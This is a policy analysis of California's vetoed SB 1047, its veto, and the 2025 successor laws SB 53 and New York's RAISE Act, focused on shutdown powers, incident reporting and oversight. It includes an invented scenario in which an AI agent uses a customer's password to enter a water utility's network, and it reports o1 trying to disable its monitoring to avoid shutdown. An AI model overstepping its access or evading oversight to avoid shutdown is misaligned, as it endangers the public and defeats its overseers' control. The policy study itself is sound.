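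Whistleblowers could have gone to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner at any time. The bill protected employees who had reasonable cause to believe that the developer was breaking the bill's safety rules or that any AI model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The second protection applied even if the model was too small to be covered and the employer had broken no law. The bill counted corporate officers as employees, along with contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks. The Attorney General could publish a complaint or pass it to the governor.

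In a June 2024 open letter, current and former employees of frontier AI companies warned that the companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the letter at the top of its analysis. Whistleblowers would have been especially valuable under SB 1047 because nearly everything else the Attorney General received would have come from the developer or an auditor it had hired.

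Cloud companies would have added little to enforcement. They would have had to keep records of customers who bought enough compute to train a covered model and provide those records on request, but they would have had no duty to report anything suspicious, so the Attorney General would have had to know which customer to ask about.

### The Board of Frontier Models and the missing experts

The Board of Frontier Models would have had nine members, starting in January 2026. The governor would have appointed five, with the Senate's approval: one member each from the open-source community and the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety, and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The Speaker of the Assembly would have appointed two academics, and the Senate Rules Committee two members of its choice. No member, including the industry's representative, could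 have served more than eight consecutive years or had a financial interest in a company that the Board regulated.

The Board's independence would have been limited. Its members could not have taken instructions from anyone, but each would have served "at the pleasure of" whoever appointed them. A governor could have dismissed five of the nine without giving a reason.

The Board would only have approved or rejected the regulations and guidance that the Government Operations Agency wrote. It would not have received incident reports, advised the Attorney General, or taken part in enforcement. Even if the Board had included an expert in biological weapons, the bill gave that expert and the Attorney General no reason to consult each other about whether a model could help build such a weapon.

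The August amendments left this gap by removing the Frontier Model Division. Calvin wrote that its three most important duties survived in the Government Operations Agency, which is fair for routine work. But the amendments dropped advising the Attorney General on possible violations and preparing guidance on AI emergencies for the governor, which would have been more useful in an emergency. The Division would have had no power to stop a model either, but it would have used developer fees to employ people whose job was to understand the reports. The final bill created no such fee.

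The Attorney General would have had to build that expertise in his own department or hire it. Estimates for two 2025 bills suggest the scale. According to the California Legislature's analysis of SB 53, the narrower successor to SB 1047, the Department of Justice expected to need eight attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries, plus outside consultants, and about $2 million a year to review incident reports, investigate and enforce the law. For SB 69, a bill on building AI expertise within the department, the Legislature's analysis gave 28 positions and $7 million a year. Neither figure is an estimate for SB 1047, whose audits and protocols would have produced more to read than SB 53's reports. By these figures, the state could have afforded a competent office, since a first penalty on the $150 million model could have paid for the larger team for two years.

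### An emergency, hour by hour

Suppose SB 1047 had become law, and that on a Friday in March 2026 something went wrong with the $150 million model, which customers use as an agent for maintaining software. The incident and its timings are invented. The rules come from the final bill and, because it set no procedure or timetable for urgent court orders, from California's general law on them.

At 6 p.m. on Friday, an engineer at the developer discovers that the model, without being asked, has used a password it found in a customer's files to enter a water utility's control network. The model is still connected. This is probably a reportable incident, which would start the 72-hour reporting period.

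By 7 p.m. the engineer has reached the senior manager responsible for the protocol, who decides what happens next. If the protocol requires a shutdown whenever the model enters an outside system without permission, the company must carry one out. Most emergencies would presumably end here, with the developer turning off its own model. But suppose this protocol requires a shutdown only after a "confirmed loss of control", and the manager thinks one bad login does not qualify. She suspends the customer's account, leaves the model running for everyone else and begins an investigation. Nobody outside the company knows about the incident yet, so the cloud company has no reason to cut off the machines, though it could.

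An engineer who disagreed could have called the Attorney General's office that night, and the bill would have protected them from retaliation. But the call might have gone unanswered, because the bill did not require the state to keep staff on duty.

At 10 a.m. on Saturday, sixteen hours after the discovery, the company sends a short incident report. The Attorney General's staff ask for the unredacted protocol, which the company must provide, although the bill sets no deadline. They can also ask the company to turn the model off until they understand what happened. It might well agree, to avoid having to explain a refusal in court later. If it refuses, the state cannot force it to do so that day.

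During the weekend, the Attorney General decides whether to sue. His lawyers must name a violation, because danger alone is not enough. Their best argument is that the company is still offering customers a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They also need a sworn statement from somebody who can read the logs, perhaps the engineer. The U.S. AI Safety Institute might help, but the bill could not require a federal body to do so. The state could look for a judge on Sunday, but the bill did not guarantee that it would find one.

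At 8 a.m. on Monday, the lawyers file the case and ask for a temporary restraining order, a short-term injunction that a judge can issue before hearing the full argument. California's court rules normally require notice to the other side by 10 a.m. on the previous court day, which would put the hearing on Tuesday. A judge can allow shorter notice in exceptional circumstances, and in this example she hears both sides at 1 p.m. The company argues that hospitals and banks use the model, and offers to block the model's access to outside networks instead of shutting it down. The judge can accept the offer, order a full shutdown or deny the request.

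At 2 p.m., 68 hours after the engineer's discovery, the judge orders a full shutdown. The company must comply unless an appeal court quickly suspends the order. How long compliance takes depends on the shutdown capability the company had to build before training. Any copy the model had placed on a stranger's computer would keep running. Under section 527 of the Code of Civil Procedure, the judge must normally hold a hearing on a longer-lasting injunction within 15 days, or 22 for good cause.

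If the company had used its full 72 hours, the Attorney General would have learned of the incident at 6 p.m. on Monday. Even with shortened notice, a hearing on Tuesday afternoon would have come about 92 hours after the discovery. Until the judge ruled, only the developer and its cloud company could have stopped the model. The bill would not have changed the governor's general emergency powers, and its final text no longer directed anyone to work out how he might use them against an AI system.

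A delay of three or four days might not matter if a model's misbehavior spreads slowly, or if the main concern is a company that keeps selling a product it knows to be dangerous. It would matter a great deal if an AI agent were out of control in a water utility's network. The bill relied on the developer's own protocol for fast emergencies, and a lawsuit could only punish a poor decision or correct it later.

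### Whether suing after the fact deters

Anthropic defended its proposal to rely on liability partly by arguing that developers know more than any agency about which precautions work. It also thought that "honest skeptics of catastrophic risk" should like this approach, because they could decline to guard against dangers they did not believe in, at their own risk. But a company that underestimates a danger also puts other people at risk.

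In August, Anthropic acknowledged that transparency alone was not enough, because companies could publish weak safety plans and face only "the very soft incentive of public disapproval". Besides liability, it suggested insurance rules or private regulators with a stake in preventing catastrophes, and thought prescriptive rules like those for aircraft might make sense in two or three years.

Eleveld and Jaisimha compared the amended bill to a law that holds an offshore drilling company accountable for negligence only after "a disastrous oil spill". In June, the Assembly committee's analysis had quoted a related warning from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that waiting for "concrete harms" would almost certainly mean regulating too late.

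The oil-spill comparison is unfair to the final bill in one respect. The state could have fined a developer whose violation created an imminent danger, even if nobody was hurt, and could have sought an injunction before any danger arose. The comparison is more accurate for a developer that cut corners for years without a near miss. That developer risked a court order to comply with the law and having to pay the state's legal costs.

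The threat of damages would probably have worked best for accidents costing tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, which a large developer could pay for and would want to avoid. It would probably have worked less well for the mass-casualty events that had prompted the bill. Under the bill's standard of care, courts were to consider whether a developer's protocol was worse than those of companies with comparable models, so if the whole industry had been careless, each company could have pointed to the others in its defence. However, that comparison was "relevant but not conclusive", so a judge could still have found them all negligent.

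Eleveld and Jaisimha's greater fear was that a weak law would let legislators who believed SB 1047 had "taken care of all that" ignore AI in later sessions. They still hoped that, if the bill passed, California would build something stronger on it.

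## The veto of September 2024

The Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August 2024 by 48 votes to 16, according to the official roll call in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024). CalMatters reported 48–15 at the time, probably because members can add or change votes after the roll closes. Forty-six Democrats and two Republicans voted yes. Seven Democrats, including Evan Low of Silicon Valley, and nine Republicans voted no. According to FastDemocracy, another 15 members did not vote. Nine of them were Democrats, two of whom were away ill.

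The Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments the next day by 30 votes to 9, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* and FastDemocracy, which both cite the same page of the Senate's journal. Thirty votes would have been enough to override a veto in the Senate, but the Assembly's 48 were six short. The nine Assembly Democrats who had not voted could have closed that gap, although members in Sacramento often abstain to oppose a bill quietly.

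Newsom received the bill on 9 September and, under a clause in Justia's *California Constitution*, had until 30 September to return it.

### The September campaign

Two days after the bill reached Newsom, Campus Technology's *California Passes AI Safety Legislation, Awaits Governor's Signature* (2024) reported that he had not taken a public position and that Google, Meta and OpenAI were among the companies urging a veto. Opponents also complained that the bill targeted developers rather than the people who misuse their systems.

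On 15 August, before the floor votes, eight Democrats from California's congressional delegation, including Zoe Lofgren, wrote to Newsom asking him to veto the bill if it reached him. Lofgren thought it focused on hypothetical extremes and neglected harms that AI was already causing. The next day Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, whose San Francisco district overlapped with Wiener's, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". Because these critics did not usually oppose regulation, their opposition made it easier for Newsom, a fellow Democrat, to refuse to sign.

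On 9 September more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, published a letter asking Newsom to sign. They wrote that the most powerful models might soon make it easier to obtain biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and that companies could feasibly test for and guard against these dangers. By the end of the month the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action counted more than 120 employees among the bill's supporters. The signatories were a small fraction of the companies' staff, but they knew how the companies tested their models, and those at OpenAI and Meta contradicted their employers' public position.

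More than 125 actors, producers, directors and musicians also signed a letter urging Newsom to approve the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*. The signers, who included Pedro Pascal, Alec Baldwin and the producer Shonda Rhimes, asked him to stand up for everyone, "not just for a few Silicon Valley giants". The actors' union SAG-AFTRA backed the bill, as did unions representing service, grocery and iron workers. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, responded with an AI-generated rock song that included the line "veto the chains that hold us down". The bill's sponsors also reported over 4,000 calls to the governor's office in September and over 7,000 petition signatures, substantial numbers for a technical bill but a small fraction of the state's roughly 22 million registered voters.

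In mid-September, Newsom said at Dreamforce, a technology conference in San Francisco, that the bill had "created its own weather system" and that he wanted regulation that "supports risk-taking, but not recklessness". He expressed concern about a chilling effect on open-source developers, distinguished the demonstrable risks of AI from the hypothetical ones, and said he could not solve for everything. In an interview with the Los Angeles Times that month, he called the bill one of those rare ones "where it depends on who the last person on the call was". He may have been joking, but the remark suggests that he had not settled the question on principle.

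Public records cannot show how much either side spent lobbying on SB 1047. California requires companies and groups that hire lobbyists to report their total payments each quarter and list the bills they lobbied on, but not to divide the total among those bills. Google's or Meta's total for the third quarter of 2024 would therefore include its lobbying on other state matters.

### What the polls measured

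The sponsors claimed the support of "77% of California voters". *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) cited a YouGov poll in which nearly 80 percent of voters nationally backed the bill. The Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored the bill, commissioned the first poll, and the Economic Security Project, which is linked to another co-sponsor, commissioned the second. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, also polled Californians three times over the summer, with margins of error of four to five points. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, commissioned its own poll.

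| Sponsor | Respondents | What the question described | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | California voters | Companies having to test AI models for safety risks | 77% support |
| AI Policy Institute, July | Californians | Safety tests, and liability for catastrophic harm if a developer had not taken precautions | 59% support, 20% oppose |
| AI Policy Institute, early August | Californians | The same | 65% support, 25% oppose |
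| AI Policy Institute, late August | Californians | The same | 70% support, 13% oppose |
| Economic Security Project | Registered voters nationwide | The bill as passed, with its safety testing | 78% support, 80% want Newsom to sign |
| California Chamber of Commerce | Californians | A new state agency, large fines for small startups, companies leaving the state | 28% support, 46% oppose |

The Chamber's result is about 40 points below the others, and most of the gap must come from the wording of the questions. The Chamber told respondents that the bill would create an agency to determine how AI models could be developed, and that it could fine small startups tens of millions of dollars for disobeying state officials. The August amendments removed that agency, the Frontier Model Division, and only a startup that passed the bill's cost thresholds would have counted as a developer. The supporters'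 questions described the bill more accurately, but they left out every argument against it, and few people oppose safety tests when a question mentions no drawbacks.

People whose answers change that much with the wording probably knew little about the bill beforehand. The polls are better evidence that Californians liked the idea of testing AI for catastrophic risks than that they had an opinion on SB 1047. Still, the AI Policy Institute's polls suggest that the industry's campaign had not turned the public against the bill by the end of August.

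The headline questions in these polls were about testing, liability and the supposed burden on business. None covered whether a company should have to be able to shut a model down, or whether a court or official should be able to order a shutdown. Neither side had much reason to ask, since the public argument was about other things.

### The veto message, passage by passage

Newsom vetoed the bill on Sunday 29 September, a day before the deadline, and explained his decision in a message to the Senate of about 700 words. Newsom (2024) began by saying that the bill would require developers and the companies that supply their computing power to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm, and would create a Board of Frontier Models "to oversee the development of these models". His description of the Board was wrong, because the Board would not have supervised any developer.

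Newsom then noted that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The sponsors' release attributes the same count to a Forbes list. That list includes only privately held firms, so it leaves out Google and Meta, which would have been among the companies the bill affected most. Newsom did not claim that the bill would drive any of the 32 away.

Newsom then praised other AI bills the Legislature had sent him that year, which responded to "current, rapidly evolving risks" such as deepfakes, misinformation, loss of privacy, disruption of work and threats to critical infrastructure. He seems to have been contrasting these present dangers with the more distant ones in SB 1047. But his list overlapped with the bill, which included attacks on critical infrastructure among its four kinds of critical harm.

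Newsom said the central question was whether to regulate according to the cost and number of computations needed to develop a model or according to "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". The bill used cost and compute to determine which developers had duties, but the duties themselves depended on risk. A developer had to test what its model could do and could not release it if the danger was unreasonable. Newsom's criticism is sound for models below the threshold, because the bill did not require anyone to examine them. He did not mention that the state could have updated the compute threshold from 2027.

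Newsom wrote that a bill covering only the largest models could give people "a false sense of security" about their control over AI. He warned that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be equally dangerous or worse. He gave no example, but President Biden's 2023 executive order contains one. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, it set a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than its general threshold, because a small model of that kind might help someone design a pathogen. This supports Newsom's point about size, but it also shows that legislators can fix the problem by adding a second threshold. Even without one, a bill that covers some dangerous models is safer than no bill unless it makes people less careful, and Newsom offered no evidence that it would.

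Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in "high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. This is a good argument about AI that screens job applicants or sets hospital priorities, where the harm depends on the setting. It works less well for the harms in SB 1047, because someone who wants help with a biological weapon can ask an ordinary chatbot that is mostly used to draft emails. The European Union's AI Act, which became law that summer, regulates high-risk uses and also puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, so legislators can combine the two approaches.

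Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted" and that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". This reads almost like a description of SB 1047, which would have required protocols and let the Attorney General seek penalties. Newsom did not explain whether he found the bill's penalties unclear, too weak or too harsh. "Bad actors" could mean negligent developers, whom the bill would have punished, or people who misuse models, whom opponents wanted the state to pursue instead.

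*Evidence.* Newsom rejected a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". The phrase is obscure, but he presumably wanted a study of how quickly models were gaining abilities and which abilities were dangerous. He pointed to work by the U.S. AI Safety Institute and to risk analyses that his own agencies were carrying out. Wiener called it "patently absurd" to imply that a bill crafted with leading AI researchers was not based on evidence. The researchers' involvement is some evidence of care, but it does not replace a published analysis of why 10^26 operations was the right threshold. Still, Newsom's demand is in tension with his refusal to wait for a catastrophe. Evidence about harms that have not yet happened must come from tests of models, and the bill would have required developers to run such tests and record the results.

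Newsom rejected the main argument of OpenAI's August letter, that AI regulation should come from the federal government rather than the states. He wrote that California had a role in addressing national security risks and that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He promised to work with legislators and experts on "legislation and regulation". On the same day he announced that Fei-Fei Li, who had campaigned against the bill, would help lead an expert group to advise on that work.

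### What Newsom did not mention

The official digest of the final bill, which BillSponsor reproduces, lists the full-shutdown capability first among the requirements a developer would have to meet before training, and later mentions the Attorney General's power to sue. Newsom mentioned neither in his veto message. He also did not use the words "liability", "penalty", "audit", "whistleblower" or "open source", although he had said at Dreamforce two weeks earlier that he was worried about open-source developers.

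Newsom also did not mention CalCompute, the public computing cloud that the Legislature had reduced to a study. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, still described the bill as establishing CalCompute.

Newsom's veto message does not object to the shutdown requirement, but that does not mean he approved of it. He had other reasons for vetoing the bill and did not need to list every fault, and critics could easily have quoted an objection to an off-switch against him after an accident.

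Unlike many of Newsom's other vetoes that autumn, his veto of SB 1047 did not cite the budget, although the bill would have created a new board and given the Attorney General years of paperwork. CalMatters (2024) calculated that he vetoed nearly 16 percent of the roughly 1,200 bills he received in 2024, usually because he thought them bad policy, redundant or too expensive. The California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2024), a file of bills open to an override, shows him citing the budget repeatedly. On 20 September he vetoed SB 892, which would have set standards for the AI systems that the state buys, citing both the budget and the disruption of work already under way.

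Newsom also asked for more evidence when he rejected other bills. He vetoed a workers' compensation bill, SB 636, partly for "lack of data". The day before the SB 1047 veto, he rejected Wiener's plan to license pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that negotiate drug prices for insurers, and told an agency to propose a way of gathering data first. His demand for an empirical analysis of AI may therefore reflect general caution about new regulation as much as anything particular to SB 1047.

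### How people explained the veto

Press reports mostly relied on the veto message. Brice summarised Newsom's objection as the bill being "too broad". That covers his complaint about basic functions but not his complaint about smaller models, which implies the bill was too narrow. Wiener noted both, describing the message as claiming that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". The Hill stressed that Newsom still saw an urgent need to act.

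The veto message therefore supports the view that Newsom objected to the bill's scope. Most of his reasons concerned scope, and he asked for rules based on risk and use. Whether he also objected to liability can only be inferred. Companies had fought hardest over who could sue them and when, and Newsom had certainly heard from them. Their complaints may have persuaded him, but he did not repeat them, and he wrote only one sentence about consequences, in which he called for severe ones.

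Some supporters thought Newsom had overridden a legislative majority for political reasons rather than the ones he gave. Teri Olle, who directed Economic Security California Action, blamed the "enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry" and saw a disconnect between the public interest and policy. The floor votes and Newsom's remark about the last person on the call are consistent with this account. So is Wiener's complaint that he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms "during the legislative process when there was time to make changes", since a governor mainly interested in fixing the thresholds could have asked for different ones in July.

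Some evidence weighs against lobbying as the explanation for the veto. California governors often keep quiet about bills until they arrive, and Newsom had just signed 17 other AI bills, by Brice's count, some of which technology companies had resisted. He also rejected the industry's favourite argument, that AI safety should be left to the federal government. Lobbying may well have tipped a decision he described as close, but no public document shows that it did. Respected researchers had also told him they opposed the bill, so he could have vetoed it out of honest doubt.

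The veto is weak evidence that no law for stopping AI models could have succeeded politically. The best evidence for that view is that the Chamber of Commerce was still attacking "kill switches" in its September request for a veto, and that Wiener had removed the express power to order shutdowns and deletions from the bill in August. But the duty to build a shutdown capability survived every committee and both floor votes, the large developers hardly contested it, and Newsom gave no opinion on it. The final bill was also a poor test of the idea. It let the state do no more than ask a judge, so a governor could have signed or vetoed it without deciding whether officials should be able to stop a model themselves.

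### No override vote

Legislators could have tried to override the veto. The law firm Allen Matkins explains in *Love That Bill Or Hate It* that the Legislature can pass few bills after the end of August in an election year, but the constitution makes an exception for vetoed bills.

The Legislature never voted on overriding the veto, although Senate staff filed another floor analysis on 10 October. The lack of a vote is little evidence of how much support SB 1047 had. On the same afternoon that it passed SB 1047, the Assembly voted 74–0 for SB 983, a bill to study charging and other alternative fuels at petrol stations. Newsom vetoed that bill too, and the Legislature did not override him.

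## What was enacted in 2025 instead

California and New York each adopted a law on the largest AI models in 2025, and both laws mainly require companies to publish and report information. Newsom's expert group delivered its advice in June. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on that advice, and Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after his veto. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December, after negotiating away several of its stricter rules.

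### The expert group and its report

Fei-Fei Li led the group with Jennifer Tour Chayes, who heads Berkeley's college of computing, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 comments and released the final version on 17 June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any bill but offered legislators principles under the motto "trust but verify".

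Newsom had asked in his veto message for rules based on evidence. The group agreed, but counted historical comparisons, simulations and adversarial tests as evidence alongside harms that had already happened. They noted that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. They also found that the evidence for the dangers SB 1047 had targeted had grown stronger since the veto. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI expected that its models would soon be able to help novices create known biological threats.

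The group wanted developers to disclose more about how they obtain data, manage risks, protect weights, test models before release and track their use. A 2024 index of 14 developers gave them average transparency scores of 31 percent on how they reduce risks and 15 percent on their models' effects on society. The group compared this with the tobacco industry, whose executives publicly cast doubt on the harms of smoking although the industry's own research had confirmed them. Because companies can publish misleading accounts, the group also wanted outside researchers to be able to test models without fear of bans or lawsuits. It also suggested protecting whistleblowers who report dangerous conduct that breaks no law, such as releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy.

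The group recommended requiring developers to report incidents and letting users report them voluntarily. The state would start with a short, narrowly defined list of harms and expand it as it learned more. The group warned that reporting can be patchy even when it is mandatory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines.

Its advice on thresholds was partly a reply to the veto message. The group agreed with Newsom that training compute is a poor measure of danger, and advised against using it alone. But it pointed out that test results and user numbers are available only after training. A duty that begins earlier, like SB 1047's shutdown requirement, therefore needs a threshold of roughly the kind Newsom had criticised. The group also cautioned against thresholds based on a company's size, because small firms can build powerful models.

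The group did not discuss whether developers should have to be able to shut down a model, or whether a court or an official should be able to order a shutdown. Shutdown comes up only in examples. Robert Tappan Morris, who released the first internet worm in 1988, could not stop it. In a test, OpenAI's o1 model sometimes tried to disable its monitoring when led to believe it would be shut down. The group concluded from such tests that oversight should cover models a company uses internally. It also praised pesticide regulation for balancing safety and farming. It described the fines, subsidies and emergency exemptions, but not the regulators' power to take a pesticide off the market.

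The group came closest to recommending a halt power when it suggested that agencies use their existing authority against risks that incident reports reveal, and look for gaps where they need new authority. Newsom had asked for advice on "suitable guardrails", which could have covered shutdown. The group did not address shutdown, which left the question open but meant that a bill based on the report would have no shutdown provision to copy.

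### Published frameworks and incident reports

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the law as the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety and transparency. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It adopts key elements of the expert group's report, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

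Like SB 1047, the law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it has no cost threshold. The developer's later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Most of the law's duties fall on "large frontier developers", meaning companies that train such models and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law defines catastrophe more narrowly than SB 1047 defined critical harm. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, and a frontier model must have caused it by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control.

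The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires each large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" describing its approach to ten subjects, including how it sets danger thresholds, protects weights, uses outside evaluators, and responds to critical safety incidents. Shutdown is not among the ten. The bill does require a developer to "comply with" its framework, so a company that promised in it to stop a model under certain conditions would have to keep the promise or change it publicly, with a justification, within 30 days. But no company has to make such a promise, whereas SB 1047 required developers to include shutdown conditions in their protocols.

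With each new model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and of how far outsiders took part in them. It must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates disaster response, confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. These summaries could give the state information about a dangerous model before its release, but earlier drafts would have made the assessments public, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 11 September.

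Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But the definition of an incident is so narrow that an emergency might not qualify until it is too late to prevent harm. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. The only other incidents that count are harm from a catastrophe and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that demonstrably raises the risk of a catastrophe.

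In the earlier hypothetical, a model entered a water utility's control network. SB 1047 would probably have required the company to report this within 72 hours. SB 53 would probably not have required a report, because nobody had been hurt and the model had not deceived its developer. The committee's staff listed the change to "those that actually result in harm" among the late amendments made to address opponents' concerns.

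### Whistleblowers, penalties and enforcement

SB 53 protects employees who report a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But the protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. SB 1047 would have protected contractors and unpaid advisers too. Legislators removed contractors from SB 53 shortly before it passed, which left unprotected many of the outside specialists who test models for dangerous abilities.

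The Attorney General enforces the safety rules by seeking penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A large developer can be penalized for failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident or breaking its own framework. For the smallest company in this class, $1 million is less than a day's revenue. According to the committee's staff, the penalties apply only to large developers, although smaller ones must also report incidents.

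SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in one respect. The state can fine a company for not publishing a safety plan even when there has been no harm or imminent danger, which the final version of SB 1047 would not have allowed.

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown capability | Required before training | None |
| Ban on unsafe release | No use or release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None |
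| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Penalties | Up to 10 percent of training compute cost, then 30 percent, after harm or imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation, with or without harm |
| Injunctions | Available to the Attorney General for any violation | None listed for the safety rules |
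| Oversight body | Board of Frontier Models, approving regulations | None; two existing agencies collect reports and give advice |

Five of the seven rows are empty. The "none" for injunctions is based on the official digest and the committee's description of enforcement, which mention only penalties for breaches of the safety rules. Bonta would have to use older laws to ask a judge to restrain a developer, as he did against OpenAI in 2026.

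SB 53 provides limited state oversight. The Office of Emergency Services reads the incident reports, and the Department of Technology must advise the Legislature every year on whether to change the law's definitions. Neither agency can order a company to take any action on a model. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered, but legislators replaced that power with the department's advice. They also removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Newsom signed separate audit laws in 2026.

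The audits would have done more than any other provision to verify what companies publish. Without them, SB 53 follows the expert group's advice closely on disclosure but much less closely on verification. The revenue threshold also went against the group's advice about company size, although the Legislature noted that smaller developers might need a separate law later.

### The industry's response

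Anthropic supported SB 53, having told Newsom in 2024 only that SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In its letter, the company contrasted SB 53's disclosure rules with "the prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". It also said the bill would require what the company and several rivals were already doing, and would stop competitors from cutting back their safety programmes to get ahead.

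SB 53 is close to what Anthropic asked for in July 2024, including the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. But it omits two parts of that proposal. One would have made developers share liability for a catastrophe if their defective plans contributed to it. The other would have let the state act before harm occurred when a catastrophic risk was imminent.

OpenAI, Google and Meta are not named on the 2025 bill's lists of supporters and opponents, and neither are Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which had campaigned against SB 1047. Their absence does not show that they approved of the bill. They may have left trade associations to take a position, and committee staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments. Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group still opposed the bill outright.

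The California Chamber of Commerce, which had urged a "no" vote on SB 1047 in 2024, took a softer tone toward SB 53 in 2025. The Chamber and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, thanked Wiener for "meaningful improvements" but said they would oppose the bill unless legislators amended it. They wanted companies to have 60 days to correct violations before any penalty, and they complained that a company could owe $1 million for a paperwork error. They also thought the state's existing whistleblower law was enough, and wanted the bill to state that a developer was not responsible for models that unrelated companies had substantially modified.

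Their lead objection was that the law was too narrow and should apply to any developer of a dangerous model, whatever its revenue. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek and the expert group's own warning about thresholds based on size. The objection was consistent with the Chamber's position in 2024. It was the strongest point in their letter, because a company with little revenue can still raise enough money to train a frontier model.

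FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists 59 Assembly members in favour of SB 53, compared with 48 for SB 1047. The Senate had passed an earlier version of SB 53 by 37 votes to 0, but accepted the final one by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). So the bill was still controversial, even though almost all the amendments favoured the industry.

### Critics who wanted more

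Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, a San Francisco Public Press article, argued that the law traded away safety and liability provisions and that legislators had weakened it after lobbying by the technology industry. The legislative record supports much of this. Committee staff listed 13 ways legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", including removing audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They called the result "much more lenient" than the enforcement in SB 1047.

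The criticism that SB 53 is weak on liability is fair when the law is compared with SB 1047, which would have let the Attorney General seek damages as well as penalties. SB 53's remedies, as staff described them, do not include damages for a catastrophe. Supporters could answer that a weaker law was better than another veto. More than 50 organisations backed the amended bill, including the Transparency Coalition, whose founders had criticised SB 1047 for letting the state act too late.

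### New York's RAISE Act

Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025, and New York's legislature passed it in June. That version applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on training compute. It required them to have safety plans and to report incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have done. The California committee's staff mentioned no shutdown duty when they compared the bill with SB 53.

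Technology companies lobbied against the bill through the autumn. Hochul first proposed replacing nearly all of it with a text modelled on SB 53. Legislators resisted, and the two sides agreed on a version that started from SB 53 but kept some of New York's additions.

Hochul signed the bill on 19 December on condition that the legislature amend it in the new year. New York governors often make such deals, which legislators carry out through chapter amendments. The text she signed still contained the ban on unsafe release, but the agreed amendments removed it, replaced the spending threshold with SB 53's $500 million revenue test, and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

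New York's law provides for more oversight than California's. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent, and must describe their safety measures "in detail" rather than just their approach. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will collect the reports and oversee compliance. Fees on large developers will fund it. California had dropped an AI office and the fees to run it from SB 1047 in August 2024. New York's office cannot stop a model, but it will have staff whose job is to understand what companies submit. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and OpenAI and Anthropic supported it.

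### Why neither law contains a halt power

The two laws show that governors in both states would sign disclosure rules, but the ban on releasing a dangerous model failed twice after legislatures had approved it. Such a ban lets the state and a judge disagree with a company about whether its model is safe enough. New York provides better evidence about the ban, because lawmakers there gave it up in direct negotiations with the governor, while Newsom's veto message never mentioned California's ban. The two laws are not independent tests of opinion, because Hochul's negotiators worked from California's text.

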